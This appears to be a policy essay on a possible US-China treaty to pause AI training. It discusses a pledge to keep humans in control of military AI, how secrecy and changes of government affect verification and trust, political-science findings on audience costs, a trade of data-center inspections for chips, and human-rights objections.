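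China's proposals start from national sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government said AI suppliers should respect the laws of the countries they sell to. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs, and objected to blocs and monopolies that keep countries from developing AI. It also urged major powers to be cautious with military AI, but did not propose banning any particular weapon.

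China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might subvert the state. If a treaty banned AI censorship, Beijing would have to repeal those rules. It could also treat an American chatbot that answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings as foreign interference.

China now has an organization to promote its approach. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The aims Xinhua lists are general, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and include no limits on weapons, surveillance or censorship. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi describes the organization as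 China's answer to the call of the Global South.

The founding members of the AI governing body China established are not all authoritarian. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, alongside Russia and Venezuela. It also reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, which a government can want without sharing China's views on censorship.

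The new organization is outside the United Nations, although a Chinese spokesman told Anadolu Agency in September that the UN should have a central role in governing AI. The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The General Assembly limited the forum to non-military AI.

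In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the statements governments submitted to the dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan's, although Japan is a democracy and has signed the Council of Europe's convention. The scholars thought governments were most likely to agree on widening access to AI, and found little in the statements about where governments could deal with its risks to peace and security. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

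None of these instruments sets binding limits on military AI. The table gives estimates of what governments would ask for in a pause treaty, based on their official texts and conduct. Individual countries' demands would differ.

| Use of existing models | Many democratic governments | Many authoritarian governments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting major military operations | A human decision | A human decision |
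| Other military uses | Few limits | Few limits |
| Cyber operations | No attacks on hospitals or power grids, but freedom to spy | Much the same |
| Surveillance at home | Human rights rules with a national security exemption | No international rules |
| Censorship at home | A ban or strict limits | No international rules |
| Political content from abroad | Free speech, with action against covert propaganda | A ban on interference in internal affairs |
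| Exports | Controls on sales to rival armies and abusive police | Open trade without political conditions |
| Use by terrorists and criminals | A ban | A ban |

The last row looks easiest to agree on. Bessent has said that future talks with China could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September summit also mentioned jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. But the two governments may not mean the same thing by misuse. American officials would think of a hacker attacking a hospital, while Chinese officials might also think of a dissident making a satirical video of Xi.

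### Testing the military pledge

According to AsiaOne, Bessent first described the Shenzhen pledge as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover every drone strike, while the second might cover little more than an invasion or a missile barrage. China's official account of the meeting, published by Xinhua, includes neither version, only Xi's general remark that AI must always remain under human control.

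Under the narrower version, a commander who ordered a drone attack on a fleet would keep the pledge even if the drones then chose their own targets. It's also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a military operation, especially if an intelligence agency carried it out.

Human involvement can be minimal in practice. An officer who has to approve 1,000 AI-suggested targets in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently.

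The United States and China have both left themselves free to deploy some autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. In 2018 China told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that the term should cover only weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would restrict them little.

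Breaking the pledge would be harder to detect than building a secret data center. A satellite can photograph a drone, but the picture won't show whether a person or a program chose the target. In combat, the other side might have reason to suspect a violation if drones kept finding new targets after jamming had cut their radio links, or if a missile battery responded faster than anyone could read a warning. Captured software or a soldier's account might confirm the violation. Most of this evidence would emerge only after the fighting had started.

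The American and Chinese militaries could keep tamper-resistant records of who authorized each major operation and when, and exchange them after an accident. They could also demonstrate their procedures during exercises. These records would not prove that an officer had thought carefully before authorizing an operation, and generals would hesitate to hand over anything that revealed how they fight. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do about AI in national security, so experts can at least discuss the subject.

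The narrow version may well hold without inspections, because no president wants software to start a war without his approval. Compliance with it would therefore be weak evidence that either government would obey a limit on training, which both would often be tempted to break.

### Secrecy and changes of government

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* regard distrust between the United States and China as a serious danger. Americans worry that China could hide a violation of an agreement, and the Chinese can worry that the next American president will tear it up.

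Secrecy lowers the odds that a state will be caught violating the treaty. Suppose 200 people in an open country know about a forbidden training run, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it within a year. The chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If fear of prison in a closed country cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 percent. In the payoff model, two equal powers facing a 2 percent risk of catastrophe needed a 59 percent chance of detection. Leaks alone would meet that threshold in the open country, but in the closed one, inspectors and spies would need about a 55 percent chance of finding the violation themselves.

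Democracies can also keep secrets. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 forced the government to admit it. Still, the worst known case of cheating on an arms treaty comes from a closed state. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a huge secret weapons program. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They kept to that story until the Soviet Union was near collapse, and the convention had no inspectors to check it.

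Measurements taken from outside a country can make up for some of its secrecy. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that the Montreal Protocol had phased out, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had probably been using it to make foam. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement and emissions fell. Air monitoring can't detect a training run, so an AI treaty would depend more on access to the sites. Chinese leaders could resist such access for the same reason Stalin's government did, which was that inspectors might also be identifying military targets.

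The United States may sign a treaty but not ratify it, or leave an agreement when a new president takes office. President Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and two years later the United States still had not ratified it. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without a Senate vote, and Trump left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. If each presidential election had a 20 percent chance of electing someone who would abandon a pause, the treaty would have about a 51 percent chance of surviving three elections.

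A treaty the Senate approved might last longer, because ratification would show support from many senators in both parties. Congress could also write the limits into domestic law, so that a president who left the treaty would still need new legislation before companies could resume training. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, and China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. That offers continuity while he remains in power, but he could reverse his policy without persuading a legislature or a court, and nobody knows what his successor would do.

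### What political scientists have found

The usual argument for trusting democracies is based on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that democratic leaders can make more believable threats because voters can punish them for backing down.

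Michael Tomz tested part of this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked Americans to judge a president in an imaginary crisis. Some read about a president who stayed out from the start, and others read about one who threatened to send troops and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who made the empty threat. The experiment shows that people dislike broken commitments in principle, but voters in a real election also care about prices, jobs and their party.

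Historical evidence is weaker. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) examined real crises and found that audience costs seldom mattered much, partly because leaders avoid making threats that would trap them. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser's *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) found that many cases in the standard data did not involve real threats. With better data, democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

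Autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, found that threats from most kinds of authoritarian government were about as effective as those from democracies. She argues that autocrats face these costs when powerful insiders can remove the leader and foreigners can see this possibility. One-party states often meet both conditions, while personal dictatorships usually don't. China is a one-party state, but Xi has concentrated power in himself, so her findings could support either trusting or distrusting China.

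In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe report survey experiments in which Chinese citizens also disapproved more when their government explicitly threatened force and then failed to act. But approval rose when the government explained its restraint as a way to win later. A government that controls the news could use similar explanations to excuse breaking a treaty.

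These studies all concern threats, but a pause is a promise, and the evidence on promises is also mixed. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* and related work from 2003, Brett Ashley Leeds found that non-democracies, major powers and countries whose political institutions had changed were more likely to break military alliances. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached nearly the opposite conclusion about democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), and attributed their lower reliability to changing majorities.

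Some autocracies sign agreements they have little intention of keeping. James Vreeland (2008) found in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* that dictatorships with several political parties tended to practice more torture than other dictatorships and were also more likely to join the UN convention against it. Promises on surveillance or censorship may be similarly unreliable, since the victims are mostly a country's own citizens. A limit on AI training is different because other governments have a direct interest in enforcing it.

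Researchers also find it hard to tell whether a treaty changes a country's behavior or merely attracts countries that would have behaved that way anyway. No government has ever joined an AI pause, so all of this evidence is indirect. It gives negotiators little reason to trust democracies or rule out deals with other states because of their form of government.

### Trading inspections for chips

Governments that don't trust each other may still be able to trade through issue linkage, which joins two disputes in one deal. In a hypothetical example, the United States wants inspectors in Chinese data centers, and China wants to buy advanced chips for civilian use, which American export controls restrict. China could admit the inspectors in exchange for access to the chips.

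| Part of the deal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of Chinese data centers | +10 | −6 |
| Chips for civilian use | −4 | +9 |
| Both together | +6 | +3 |

With nothing in return, China would lose 6 points by accepting inspections and the United States would lose 4 by selling the chips, so each would refuse. Trading the two concessions leaves both better off, even if neither cares about the other's welfare or shares its political values.

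However, if all the chips arrived first and China then refused the inspectors, the United States would lose 4 and China would keep 9. Exchanging chips and inspections in small steps would reduce that risk.

American officials would also worry that civilian chips might end up with the Chinese army or police. Suppose diversion would reduce the deal's value to the United States by a further 15 points. The deal would be worthwhile for Washington only if the chance of diversion was below 40 percent. Keeping the chips in monitored buildings, as MIRI's draft proposes, could reduce that chance. But if monitoring made the chips less useful, so that China valued them at 5 points instead of 9, China would lose a point overall and refuse the deal.

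Adding issues doesn't always help. Suppose the United States also demanded limits on Chinese censorship, and these limits would raise the American result by 2 points but lower China's by 8, from +3 to −5. The United States would then have to give up at least 5 more points to get China to agree, which is more than the 2 it would gain from the limits. An American negotiator who cared mainly about stopping dangerous training would drop the demand.

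### Objections from human rights

That calculation leaves out the people the Chinese government censors and watches. Critics could reasonably fear that a pause would protect the major powers from each other while allowing repression to continue, or even assisting it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Chips sold for hospitals could end up being used for surveillance too.

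A treaty might also take away a means of punishing abuses. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. MIRI's draft generally allows chip sales between members, which would make such restrictions harder to justify, and its halt might last for decades.

Supporters can answer that China's government censors and monitors its people without a treaty, and that a pause would at least keep it from getting much more powerful tools. This is persuasive if the treaty only stops training, but less so if China also receives chips or a promise that other governments will stop criticizing it. Negotiators could exclude police and security agencies from the chip sales and state that members may still impose sanctions over human rights. China would value this deal less, but in the example it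 would still gain as long as the chips remained worth more than 6 points to it.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a precedent for including human rights in a bargain over security. Western governments accepted the inviolability of Europe's postwar borders, which the Soviet Union wanted, and the Soviet Union accepted commitments on human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group to report violations. The authorities imprisoned or exiled many of its members, and the group disbanded in 1982, but dissidents and Western governments kept citing the commitments throughout the decade. A weak clause can therefore be useful to people inside a country, though negotiators should not expect quick results.

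Democracies misuse AI as well. Dutch tax officials used a self-learning system to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In the wider scandal, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021, after the parents had suffered for years. Citizens of an authoritarian state would have much less chance of forcing that outcome.

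Democracies also use AI surveillance. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found it in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. The count includes lawful uses, and rich countries can afford more technology, so it does not show that democracies are more repressive. It does suggest that a treaty should restrict specific practices, such as tracking journalists or identifying everyone at a protest, wherever they occur. Democratic governments would have to accept the same limits on their own security agencies. If they refused, China could answer their demands by proposing the national security exemption that the Council of Europe wrote for its own convention.
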